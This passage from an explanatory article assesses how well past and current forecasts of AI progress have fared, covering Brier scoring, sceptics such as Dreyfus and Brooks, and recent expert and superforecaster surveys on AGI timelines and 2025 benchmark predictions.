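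Forecasts should be judged on their confidence as well as on how close they came to the right year. The Brier score is the squared difference between the probability someone gave to an event and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible score. Yudkowsky was about 95% confident in 2001 that a singularity would come by 2020, which scores 0.90. Cotra gave transformative AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2031, which will score 0.01 if it doesn't arrive by then. If it does, her forecast will score 0.81, almost as bad as Yudkowsky's, but for giving too low a probability.

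The sceptics have a mixed record. In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that people don't think by following explicit rules, so the AI programs of the day would soon reach their limits. They did, and Muehlhauser considers his criticisms largely correct, for roughly the right reasons. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, call his work very prescient. They point out that the leading computer scientists who planned the 1956 Dartmouth conference, where AI research began, should have been much more reliable than Dreyfus, an outsider, but were much less so.

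But Dreyfus often wrote that something was impossible for a "digital computer" when he meant one running the programs of the time. Taken literally, several of those statements were wrong. The librarian Mortimer Taube made a similar mistake in 1961, when he argued that translation needs intuition and that computers can't have any. Computers now translate well, whether or not they have intuition.

Some arguments against thinking machines make no testable predictions. The philosopher John Searle argued in 1980 that running a program is never enough to make a machine understand anything. A machine that behaved exactly like a person would not refute him, so his argument doesn't help predict when machines will be able to do human work.

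Rodney Brooks has made his scepticism much easier to check by publishing a list of dated predictions on 1 January 2018 and scoring them every year since. In *Predictions Scorecard*, he marks some events "no earlier than" a given year and others "not in my lifetime", which he defines as after 2049. He expected no robot that seems as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog before 2048, so one built in 2035 would prove him wrong.

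### How do forecasters work now?

Many forecasters now define the event precisely, give probabilities for several dates and repeat their forecasts regularly, but the wording of the question still greatly affects the answer. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. The equivalent date for automating every occupation was 2116, although the two events are nearly the same.

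The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) uses a stricter definition of AGI. The system must outperform 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of a person. In April and May 2026, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming that happens, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance of it happening before 2039 and a 25% chance of it happening after 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047.

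Participants in the same survey also made a short-term forecast of how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, measured by the time a human expert needs. AI could complete 1.5-hour tasks when the survey opened, and the experts' median forecast was 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had already reached 3 hours and 6 minutes.

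Short-range questions provide the feedback that Armstrong and Sotala thought AI forecasters lacked. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scored 421 people who had predicted the year ahead. Their median forecasts were very close on two of five AI tests. On FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, they predicted 40% and the best score was 40.7%. On a test of hacking skills, they were 20 points too low. They also expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion.

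Predicting one year well may be only weak evidence that someone can predict 2030 or 2050. Half of the participants expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and the other half expected this later. Both groups predicted 2025 about equally well, so their scores were no reason to prefer either group's long-range dates.
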